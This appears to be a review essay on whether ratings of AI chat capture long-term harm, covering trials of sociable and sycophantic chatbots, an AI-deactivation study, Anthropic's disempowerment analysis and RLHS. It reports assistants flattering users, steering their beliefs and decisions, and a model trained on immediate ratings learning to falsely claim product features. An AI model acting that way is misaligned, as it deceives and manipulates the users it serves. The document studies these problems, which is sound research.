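Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two normally rise and fall together, as when someone enjoys a restaurant and books another table. But one can change without the other. A gambler, for example, may still feel a strong pull towards a slot machine that no longer gives much pleasure.

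For AI training, such a split between liking and wanting would mean that enjoyment and return visits lead to different conclusions about the same product. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by engagingness and likeability. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress. Every Friday, they asked people how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

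People with sociable models scored 6.0 points higher on this measure than people with distant ones. They also felt more understood, by 10.3 points, and were slightly more inclined to rely on the AI and tell it personal things. Separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week across all doses, while the feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, and both changes were somewhat faster at the sociable end. Attachment therefore grew as the sense of being understood declined. Kirk and colleagues point out that friendships and marriages also lose their early excitement, but a healthy relationship usually brings deeper understanding as attachment grows.

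The rise in distress came mainly in the fourth week, which makes it hard to interpret. In the first three weeks, "finished this week" meant a weekend without the AI, but in the fourth it meant losing the AI for good, along with a paid daily routine that 93% of participants had enjoyed. Participants could have been sadder in the final week without being more attached, just because they were losing more. A steady increase in distress from the first week would have been much better evidence that wanting grows with use.

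At the end of the month, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and they could say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra money, but 44% did it. They reported more separation distress than the rest, 65.6 points compared with 35.9. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as in the single-session trial, where the implied rate is a little under 30%. The lack of random assignment weakens this comparison, and a month of daily contact might also make people more polite without making them more dependent.

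The goodbye test also did not separate sociable models from distant ones overall. Goodbyes were most common at the moderately sociable dose, but the coldest model also received many. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other doses.

The answers about future use are stronger evidence. Before and after the month, people rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to seek companionship from an AI. After adjustment for their first answers, those with sociable models scored 5.8 points higher than those with distant ones, and those who had discussed their emotions scored 7.5 points higher than those who had debated policy. Random assignment supports both results. In the single-session trial, neither difference was reliable a month later. The ratings measure only people's intentions, which they may not act on.

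### The 23% whose wanting rose as liking fell

Average trends can hide different individual ones, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether liking and wanting rose or fell for each person. This gives four profiles:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Liking rose over the month for 59% of people. Habituation to the sociable models was an average effect that many people did not experience. The 23.0% who wanted the AI more while liking it less matter most for the argument about dependence.

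This profile was more common with sociable models. Kirk and colleagues calculate one additional case for every 23 people who used a sociable model instead of a distant one. Among those who also discussed their emotions, there was one additional case for every 11, compared with people who debated policy with a distant model.

These figures also imply that the profile was common even among people whose models were not sociable. A rough calculation from the published ratios puts it at about 25% of people with sociable models and 21% of those with distant ones. Among people who argued about policy with a deliberately cold AI, it was about 18%, and it is hard to believe that nearly a fifth of them were becoming dependent on it.

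The way the researchers sorted people may explain part of this. The main classification used only the direction of each trend, so a tiny rise in wanting counted the same as a large one. A jump in the last week could also be enough to count as a rise. If someone's sadness on the four Fridays was 30, 30, 30 and 40, a straight line through those scores rises by 3 points a week, although nothing changed until the AI was about to disappear. If the same person found the AI slightly less engaging each day, they would probably be counted in the 23%.

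### A month without measurable benefit

Rising attachment would be less worrying if people benefited from it, but the trial found neither benefit nor harm from a sociable AI. Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Sociable and distant models produced practically the same results, differing by 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health. The margins of error rule out all but small effects in either direction.

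In the emotional conversations, participants reported their feelings immediately before and after. They felt about 2.5 points more positive after talking to a sociable model than after talking to a distant one, but this benefit shrank over the month.

People who spent the month discussing their emotions with the AI finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional-conversation group was no worse off than people who had used the AI only once, while the policy group was slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations took up time people could have spent on something better for them. This interpretation is tentative because it relies on a comparison between the two trials.

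Four weeks of short conversations may also be too little to make a person more or less lonely or anxious. The participants were a cross-section of adults, and an average effect near zero could hide serious harm to a few vulnerable people or real help for the very isolated.

### The dispute over dependence

Kirk and colleagues describe the 23% as showing "signals of dependency formation". They did not observe severe dependence, which they say means pursuing something despite harm, and they suggest that the pattern may be better described as heavy use that crowds out healthier activities.

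In *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should not call heavy chatbot use an addiction without convincing evidence of, among other things, negative consequences and impaired control. They see the concern as part of a long history of moral panics over new technology. The British trial cannot show addiction by their standard, because average wellbeing did not fall and participants, who were paid to follow a schedule, had no opportunity to try to stop and fail.

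Part of the dispute is about questionnaires. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues count at least four scales of "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026), scales of this kind may confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence. A programmer who feels stuck when ChatGPT is offline may get the same score as someone who is emotionally dependent on it. Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026), cites a study that makes attachment part of the definition of generative AI addiction, which it describes as excessive attachment to AI systems combined with difficulty in stopping. Kirk and colleagues took their Friday questions from research on human relationships, so high scores on them are better evidence of attachment than of addiction.

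The argument for addiction relies more on severe cases. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries in which people described being addicted to chatbots. They identified three types of addiction, involving escapist role play, artificial companions and endless questioning. According to a University of British Columbia article, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), the researchers see a strong case for AI addiction and think the design of chatbots could be partly to blame. The article also notes that AI addiction is not yet a clinical diagnosis. The Reddit entries show that some people feel they have lost control of their chatbot use, which an average over 2,000 volunteers could easily miss, but not how common this is or whether the same people would have lost control over something else.

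Users' reactions to losing a companion are similarly ambiguous. When the companion app Replika removed its erotic role play, users expressed grief, anger and distress. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026) compares these reactions to withdrawal without making a diagnosis. But people also grieve when a friend moves away. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (2026), a systematic review of such losses, states that the available evidence does not establish emotional dependency on companion AI as a clinical disorder.

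Many other studies survey people only once. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (2026) reports that high scores for dependence go together with fatigue, procrastination and poorer wellbeing, but a single survey can't show which came first, even if the respondents have used a companion app for years. The British trial is much stronger here because it assigned the dose at random and followed the same people. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* describes another randomised study that lasted several weeks, with mixed results. Heavy or emotionally expressive use went with more reliance and loneliness for some people, while others seemed to gain short-term relief. Participants probably chose how much to use the AI, so lonelier people may simply have used it more.

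Better measures of wanting would focus on what people do. *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* (2026), which reports an experiment with a three-turn conversation, recommends that longer studies record whether people come back, how they react when the AI is temporarily unavailable and whether it replaces human support. Kirk and colleagues measured how people felt about a permanent ending and what they intended to do later. A follow-up study could stop paying participants after the fourth week, leave the AI online and see who still talks to it.

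## Can ratings stay high while harm builds up outside the conversation?

Researchers who follow users for weeks can ask about the AI or about the rest of the users' lives. The four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI collected the same ratings after every session and found that part of the AI's appeal wore off. But repeated ratings detect only changes in what people think of the AI. Someone who becomes a little less happy with their friends because of the AI may keep rating it highly if they don't see the connection.

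*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of sycophancy. In the longest, a three-week experiment, people consistently rated a sycophantic AI above a neutral one but were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social contact.

### What flattery provides in one conversation

All these studies used GPT-4o. The sycophantic version had instructions to affirm the user's views and reasoning. For the neutral version, the software generated an ordinary reply and then used a second call to a language model to remove any praise or agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues added this step because language models tend towards sycophancy even without instructions, so their neutral version was probably less flattering than an ordinary chatbot. Two of the studies also included a challenging version, which questioned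 the user's views.

The first study asked 228 people what support they would want with a personal problem, either from an AI or from someone close to them. They wanted much more emotional support (by 0.77 standard deviations) and validation (by 0.64) from someone close to them than from an AI, but about the same amount of practical information from both. A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary from person to person, and psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small and 0.8 large.

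In the second study, 391 people discussed such a problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral AI. They rated the sycophantic one 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for validation, but no higher for information. So flattery provided what people said they mainly wanted from friends and family.

In the third study, 592 people said what they expected from talking about the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had just used the sycophantic AI thought it would take more effort to make that person understand, by 0.18 standard deviations, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough, by 0.26 standard deviations. They answered minutes after the chat, and nobody checked whether the later conversation took place or how it went.

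*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that one interaction with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and more convinced that they were right. They still trusted and preferred the sycophantic models, even when the advice was bad, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. A rating can therefore miss harm that occurs on the first day, before habituation or any other slow process has begun.

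### Three weeks of personal advice

For the three-week experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. People in the AI groups had four conversations a week, each at least seven turns long. They chose from 16 topics, all involving something questionable the user had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked these topics because uncritical support could do real damage there, so the results may overstate the effect of flattery in everyday use.

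| Measure | What it concerns | Sycophantic compared with neutral AI |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | The conversation | Higher, and rose faster |
| Helpfulness, mood afterwards, intention to follow the advice | The conversation | Higher |
| Certainty about one's own view | The conversation | No reliable difference |
| Satisfaction with real-world social contact | Life outside it | Lower (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7) |
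| Time spent with other people | Life outside it | No reliable difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | Life outside it | No reliable difference |

Feeling understood was the only session rating that rose over the three weeks; the others stayed flat or fell slightly. It rose a little with the neutral AI, but it started higher and rose faster with the sycophantic AI, even though the AI kept no memory between conversations.

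Each week the researchers also asked how inclined people were to seek personal advice from their AI and from close friends and family. People still leaned towards friends and family, but those with the sycophantic AI did so by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale. This shift appeared early and lasted for the rest of the experiment.

The difference in social satisfaction is small, at 0.19 points, or 0.20 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if flattery had no effect. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects still matter when hundreds of millions of people use these systems. They also found that the main effects were not concentrated among people with few social ties or high prior trust in AI advice.

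There are good reasons to wait for a replication. The researchers preregistered social satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. Three of their four primary outcomes (feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and the tendency to rate oneself above average) did not differ reliably between the sycophantic and neutral groups. The statistical correction accounted for multiple comparisons between groups but not for the number of outcomes, and with enough outcomes one or two will usually differ by chance.

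The comparison also doesn't show whether flattery lowered satisfaction or neutral conversations raised it. And since the two figures are averages over the three weeks, they don't show whether the gap grew. Ibrahim and colleagues say the effects could intensify or level off over months or years.

### Higher standards or worse advice?

Ibrahim and colleagues think flattery from an AI makes other people's company less satisfying by comparison. People who used the neutral AI felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but this gap was only 0.13 points among those who used the sycophantic AI. The narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on social satisfaction, while feeling understood by the AI did not explain the effect on its own.

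This analysis is weaker than the randomised comparison because nobody randomly assigned the gap. Someone who had argued with a friend that week would probably feel less understood by other people and less satisfied with their social life, whatever the AI had done. The two measures would then be correlated even if the AI had not raised anyone's standards.

Bad advice is another possible explanation. The sycophantic AI's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others, and people were more inclined to follow it. If some of them refused to help a friend, the friendship may have got worse. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a related idea on 1,099 other people, and a single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not increase how much they blamed the other person in a conflict. That counts against one version of the explanation, but it provides little evidence about the effect of following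 such advice for three weeks.

### Repeating a rating and measuring something else

If a developer surveyed these participants after every session and trained a reward model only on ratings from the third week, the sycophantic AI would still beat the neutral one on helpfulness and mood, and its lead on how understood participants felt would be larger than in the first week. Using later ratings would have reduced the reward for a sociable style in the British trial, but here it would reward flattery just as much or more. The harm appears only in participants' answers to a question about something other than the AI.

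Detecting the harm also requires a comparison group. A score of 5.51 out of 7 looks like a satisfactory social life, so a developer who had given everyone the sycophantic AI would have had no reason to worry. Individual users can't know how satisfied they would have been after three weeks with a different assistant, so asking them whether the AI has affected their friendships would probably not reveal a difference of a fifth of a point.

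A study's comparison group determines what it can show. A 28-day study conducted with OpenAI had no group without a chatbot, as a co-author points out in MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*. The study could therefore compare different ways of using ChatGPT, but not using it with not using it.

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked people to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, and compared them with people who carried on as usual. Relative to the comparison group, those asked to have the conversations became lonelier, had more depressive feelings, were less satisfied with their lives, and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), which puts the total sample at 12,365 French adults, reports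 that they still rated the conversations as enjoyable.

Fréget told Osmonbekov that talking to an AI might prolong brooding and leave someone less inclined to go out or call a friend. But the comparison group had no daily task, so the experiment can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of dwelling on one's problems every day.

A smaller Canadian experiment dealt with this by including a journaling group. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that talking to a chatbot reduced students' negative mood, but two weeks later only those who had texted another student were less lonely. The chatbot had expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a rater comparing the messages might well have preferred it. The students' later behavior was a better guide, since those paired with another student were the most likely to keep up the routine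 after the study. So returning to a product can sometimes indicate a benefit, although people may also return to a person out of politeness or friendship.

The evidence on loneliness is mixed. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication, describes experiments in which a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness after 15 minutes about as much as talking to another person did. The benefit appeared again when people chatted with it daily for a week. Perhaps a chatbot relieves loneliness for a few hours without changing how lonely someone is in general, though differences in chatbots and participants across studies could also explain the conflicting results.

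### Why might flattery last when sociability fades?

In the last of the five studies, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people compare the styles directly. Each person discussed a personal problem for three turns with each of the three AIs, unlabeled and in random order, and then picked the one they would most want to continue talking to. 54.6% picked the sycophantic AI, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

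These were still first impressions. Ibrahim and colleagues did not offer the same choice to people who had used one of the AIs for three weeks, so nobody knows whether the 54.6% figure would rise or fall with experience. Ratings from the three-week experiment suggest that the appeal lasts at least that long, but the sociable models in the British trial lost some of their appeal.

One possible explanation is that flattery changes with the subject. An AI's jokes and stories about itself may become predictable after a dozen conversations, but each new dilemma gives it something new to approve of. People may also recognize friendliness as a style and get used to it, but take agreement as a sign that they are right. Anat Perry, a social psychologist who was not involved in the study by Cheng and colleagues, told Scientific American that the more people work with a language model, the more of these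 subtle flattering comments they see, and that the comments make them feel good.

This explanation is conjecture, and some evidence goes against it. The sociable models in the British trial were probably sycophantic too, yet people's sense of being understood declined in that trial and rose in the American experiment. The two trials used different language models, subjects and schedules, and the British one compared its sociable models with deliberately cold ones. To test the explanation, researchers would have to vary warmth and agreement separately and ask everyone the same questions for at least a month.

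### Two weeks without AI

Some harms may have little to do with the style of the replies. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers paid 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to stop using AI assistants. They randomly assigned 306 people to stop for fourteen days and 319 to stop for one. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device.

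Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. The fourteen-day group also saw others in person more often (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more socially supported (by 0.10). Their mood, general wellbeing and working hours did not reliably change.

Few of these people used ChatGPT for company. For 84.4%, productivity was the most frequent use, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected. Zhao and colleagues suggest that practical help from an AI replaces small exchanges with other people. When the fourteen-day group described how their social life had changed, 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to people instead of an AI, for example to get a recipe from a relative or to brainstorm with colleagues. But 42.3% described little or no change, and another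 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, which a break from almost any app might provide.

If this explanation is right, a reward model would have trouble learning about the harm even from raters who knew about it. Suppose someone asks an AI for a recipe and gets two good answers, either of which would replace a call to their mother. The lost call lowers the value of both answers equally, so their choice reflects only which recipe looks better. A third answer might suggest phoning her, but someone who wants to start cooking would probably not pick it.

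Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations, about half the size of the difference in social satisfaction in the sycophancy experiment. With an effect that size, a random person from the group that stopped for longer would be less lonely than a random person from the other group about 53% of the time. Zhao and colleagues planned their sample to detect an effect of 0.3. Repeated surveys made the measurement more precise, but when a study detects an effect much smaller than it was designed for, the estimate is often too high.

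Dolan (2026) notes in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* that the work had not yet been peer reviewed and that the main analysis departed from the registered plan. The researchers had planned to compare the first survey with the last, but they also used every survey in between. A check closer to the original plan gave estimates of similar size and direction.

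Unequal dropout could also have distorted the result. About 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group, who had an $80 bonus at stake rather than $5.71. If people in the one-day group dropped out because they were busy with friends, those who remained would be lonelier than the group as a whole, and giving up AI would look more beneficial than it was. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for dropout, but they could only use the variables they had measured.

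Expectations are harder to rule out. The one-day break was meant to disguise the purpose of the study, but people who had gone two weeks without AI knew they had, and some may have expected to feel more sociable. The sample also included only people who would give up AI for $40 a week. Those who rely on it most would probably have refused, and a break might have affected them differently.

Two weeks after the break ended, the fourteen-day group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely. They said they were using AI less than the other group, but the records of those who shared their ChatGPT data showed no reliable difference in use. The break may have restored social habits that continued after people went back to ChatGPT. The result may also depend on who replied, since only 442 of the original 625 people answered this survey.

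The experiment also found that the break reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while how much time they used ChatGPT each day made no difference to the effect. That would fit harm that builds up over months as people get out of the habit of asking each other for help. But account age wasn't randomly assigned, and early users may differ from later ones in many other ways.

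## Do people judge an answer differently once they have acted on it?

Many consequences of an answer are easy to notice, though few people would notice that an AI had made them slightly less satisfied with their friends. Suppose a student needs a laptop whose battery lasts through an eight-hour day and asks an assistant to choose between three models. The assistant recommends the cheapest, at $600, and says its battery will easily last all day. The student rates the reply five out of five and buys the laptop. A week later, the battery runs out at two in the afternoon.

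The student's rating of five was a prediction about how the purchase would turn out, and most of what they knew about the battery came from the assistant they were rating. A hindsight judgement is a rating that someone gives after acting on a reply or learning how things turned out. The student's hindsight rating would probably be much lower, even though they still want the same things from a laptop.

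### Two ratings, two days apart

Both judgements are hard to collect from real users, because the second has to come after the user has acted on the answer. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this with BITE, a Chrome extension that works with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

During a chat, a language model checks whether the conversation fits one of nine topics, such as shopping, travel or homework. If it does, a pop-up asks the user to rate the reply on a five-point scale for qualities such as relevance, accuracy and trustworthiness. BITE then checks the emails the user opens in Gmail. When an email is on the same topic and resembles the conversation closely enough, BITE shows the user the old exchange and asks whether they would now rate it differently. In the laptop example, an order confirmation might trigger this.

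BITE compares an email with the conversation by dividing the number of distinct words they share by the number that appear in either, and it requires a result above 0.5. This test is crude because an email with 100 distinct words can never match a conversation with 300, since even a complete overlap gives only a third. A short order confirmation would therefore often fail to trigger the second rating. A matching email also doesn't prove that the user followed the advice, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues treat it only as a proxy.

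Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, of which 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | .045 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above .1 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | .083 |

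The p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the second ratings did not really tend to be higher or lower than the first. Only the p-value for trust is below .05, the usual threshold, though all five averages moved in the unfavourable direction.

### How much can eight people show?

The result for trust is fragile. Five independent tests have a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value below .05 by luck alone. A standard correction for five tests would require a p-value below .01.

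Ratings from the same person are not independent either. One participant who became more sceptical of AI could lower a dozen ratings. The published figures suggest that some of the results came from very few people. If the 29 falls in clarity were independent, the chance of there being no rises among them would be less than one in 100 million. But the reported p-value is .068, which is what this type of test gives for only four changes, all of them falls. Gebreegziabher and colleagues do not state the unit of their test, but they may have averaged each person's ratings, with only four people changing their view of clarity. That would be a sensible way to handle repeated ratings, but the result for trust would then come from at most eight numbers.

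Homework made up 69% of the captured use and shopping made up less than 10%, so the study contains little about purchases, trips or other decisions with obvious consequences. A student might also wait longer than two days for a grade.

The study had no comparison group that gave a second rating without a related email. Some people would have changed their answers anyway, and asking whether they would rate a reply differently may encourage them to do so. One participant said the repeated surveys had made them more aware of how affirming the AI was. The fall in trust could therefore be partly due to taking part in the study.

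The interviews provide better evidence of why people change their minds. An estate agent repeated ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to colleagues with complete confidence, until one of them explained that the policy was no longer in force. Another participant followed a recipe, needed YouTube to understand it and ended up with less food than expected, though BITE had not collected ratings for that conversation. New information also raised some ratings. A teaching assistant found a reply more relevant and accurate after reading several papers on the same project.

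Later judgements have their own errors. Gebreegziabher and colleagues cannot rule out hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. Suppose the assistant had correctly told the student that the battery had a 90% chance of lasting all day, but it ran out early. A rating of one out of five would be too low for good advice. Bad luck averages out over many buyers, but hindsight bias doesn't, because it makes most disappointed buyers too harsh.

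### What Claude's users approved of

In a much larger study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and elsewhere, compared how users rated conversations with and without signs that they had acted on the AI's words. The researchers looked for conversations in which Claude, Anthropic's assistant, might distort a user's beliefs, replace their value judgements or take over decisions that should express their values. Examples include confirming that someone is the victim of a conspiracy, declaring a partner "toxic" and writing a break-up message for the user to send word for word.

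The researchers call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows whether harm followed. When a transcript does contain signs of harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message, they call the disempowerment "actualized". Claude Opus 4.5 classified the transcripts. More than 95% of its ratings were within one point of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-point scale.

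Anthropic estimates that, among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

Sharma and colleagues ran the same analysis on more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. But the share was well below average when there were signs that a user had made a value judgement or taken an action that was not really their own.

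The drop follows partly from the definitions, so it may not show the student's change of mind on a large scale. The signs that an action went wrong include expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me". Someone who has just typed that is unlikely to click thumbs-up, so the drop would appear even if most people who followed Claude's advice were pleased with it. The researchers also compared different conversations, not the same person's ratings before and after acting. A user who clicked thumbs-up, sent the message, regretted it and never came back would count only as satisfied.

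The people who click these buttons may also differ from other users. Anthropic notes that they are more likely to respond to conversations that stand out as very good or very bad.

Users who showed signs of having adopted a false belief because of the AI were an exception, and still gave more thumbs-up than average. Some had acted on these beliefs by sending confrontational messages or ending relationships, yet most continued to believe them. Acting on advice improves a person's judgement only if the result shows them that the advice was wrong. The student finds out in one afternoon, but someone who leaves a partner because an AI called the partner manipulative may never learn whether it was true.

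In the December sample, signs of an adopted false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations and signs of a regretted or inauthentic action in 0.018%. If these rates are a fair guide, asking people again later would probably miss many of the worst cases. Both rates are probably underestimates, because the researchers could see only what users typed in a single conversation.

### What the reward model preferred

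Developers do not have to train directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which a user invites a disempowering reply, for example by asking what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each.

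The test uses best-of-N sampling, which generates N replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger N approximates stronger training on that reward. Suppose half of all possible replies are disempowering. With N = 5, a reward model that always scored these replies below the others would reduce their share of the chosen replies to about 3%, since one would be chosen only if all five were disempowering. A reward model whose scores were unrelated to disempowerment would leave the share at 50%.

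The real reward model behaved much more like the indifferent one. Choosing the highest-scoring reply barely changed the share of disempowering replies. This is less alarming than the thumbs data, which would suggest that training favours such replies. Perhaps the training for honesty and harmlessness offset what users like. But a developer could not rely on this reward model to remove the problem. The result is only a rough guide, because the prompts were artificial and the researchers found that their automatic grader sometimes scored replies differently with no apparent difference between them.

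### Why immediate ratings reward high expectations

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain how training on early ratings can make an assistant misleading even though nobody wants it to be. They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation:

foresight value = expected benefit, using what the person believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected benefit, using beliefs about the world that the conversation did not influence

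Say a laptop that lasts all day is worth +1 to the student and one that does not is worth −1. After talking to the assistant, the student thinks the $600 laptop has a 95% chance of lasting all day, so the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If the real chance is 20%, the hindsight value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

An assistant can raise the foresight value by finding a better laptop or by making the same laptop sound better. The second is often easier and works on every customer who can't check, so training on immediate ratings makes replies that oversell the laptop more common. Confident wording cannot raise the hindsight value of a given purchase, because it doesn't change the laptop's battery.

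### Showing the rater a simulated outcome

Liang and colleagues point out that exposing people to real consequences to train a model would be impractical and sometimes unethical. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), uses a language model to simulate the consequences instead. After the conversation, a real or simulated customer decides what to buy. The language model then generates an outcome, such as whether the product has the feature the customer needed, and the rater sees this before giving feedback. Training then proceeds as usual, with either a separate reward model or direct preference optimisation.

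The paper also contains a theorem about how close such feedback comes to a judgement that takes every later consequence into account. Suppose the rater sees N steps of the future after the conversation. The probability that they prefer outcome A to outcome B then lies between these limits:

σ(k × (D − e)) and σ(k × (D + e)), where e = γ^(N+1) × M

Here σ is the logistic function, D is the difference in value between the two outcomes, and k measures how consistently the rater chooses the better one. M is the largest difference in value that could build up, and γ (gamma), a number below 1, sets how much less each later step counts than the one before. The error e shrinks as the rater sees more of the future.

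How fast the possible error shrinks depends heavily on γ. If each step is a day and γ is 0.9, a month of hindsight reduces the possible error to about 4% of M. If γ is 0.99, which gives distant consequences more weight, the same month reduces it only to 73%. The theorem's guarantee is therefore weak for choices such as a career change, whose main effects may come years later.

It also assumes that raters choose according to a Bradley-Terry-type formula, that the benefit at each step is bounded, and that the outcomes raters see are right. A rater with hindsight bias would break the first assumption. A poor simulator would break the last, and the formula has no term for simulator errors.

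### Shopping experiments with simulated and real customers

Liang and colleagues tested RLHS on shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. In the shopping task, the assistant had access to the features of three products, and the customer had one absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The main measure, "true utility", was −1 for a purchase that failed the requirement and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest 8K television on offer costs $900, buying it scores 1, while buying another 8K television for $1,200 scores 0.75.

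The training feedback came from Llama-3.1-70B, not from people. The model simulated the customers, their decisions and the outcomes, and compared pairs of conversations to produce 10,000 training examples for each task. The assistants were two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

The Llama-2 assistant trained by reinforcement learning on immediate feedback averaged a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training with simulated hindsight lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised true utility to 0.18. Direct preference optimisation gave similar results.

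The researchers then recruited 200 people online to shop with a Llama-3 assistant trained in one of the two ways. Each participant received a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement and chose whether to keep or return it. Everyone rated the service again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
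|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were about the same for a misleading assistant and a mostly honest one, but the second ratings differed by more than a point. A reward model trained only on the first ratings would have no basis for scoring the honest assistant higher.

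However, participants in the experiment only read about the consequence of their decision in an on-screen message and did not have to live with it. The task took about five minutes, and nobody spent their own money. Real buyers might be angrier about a bad laptop, or they might get used to it and stop caring. The researchers also chose tasks in which immediate ratings were likely to fail, because customers could not see the features for themselves.

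### A simulated future is only as good as the simulator

Liang and colleagues argue that RLHS can work even with an inaccurate simulator. The simulator is not given the conversation, so the assistant's claims cannot make its forecast rosier. This removes the incentive to exaggerate, but the simulator's mistakes can still create other incentives. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the $600 laptop's battery will last all day, training will reward the assistant for selling that laptop, even if the assistant describes the battery modestly.

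The researchers also tested a weaker simulator by having the 7-billion-parameter assistant model simulate the outcomes itself. True utility was 0.12 with this simulator, 0.18 with the larger one, and −0.71 with immediate feedback. Even the weaker simulator helped a lot in this task, where the outcome depended mainly on whether a product had one particular feature. Predicting how a partner will react to a message is much harder, and Sharma and colleagues found the highest rates of disempowerment potential when the topic was relationships. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for situations that unfold in several stages.

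The simulated rater, a language model, could also be wrong. Liang and colleagues checked it by having 30 people compare two assistants in each of ten scenarios, and it agreed with the majority every time. But a model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about 6% of the time. Majority votes also don't show how individuals differ, and simulated users predicted those differences poorly in PRISM-X.

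Training on real outcomes would avoid the simulator's errors. BITE collects later ratings from people who may have acted on a reply, but Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not train a model on those ratings. Sharma and colleagues list learning from users' long-term outcomes as future work.

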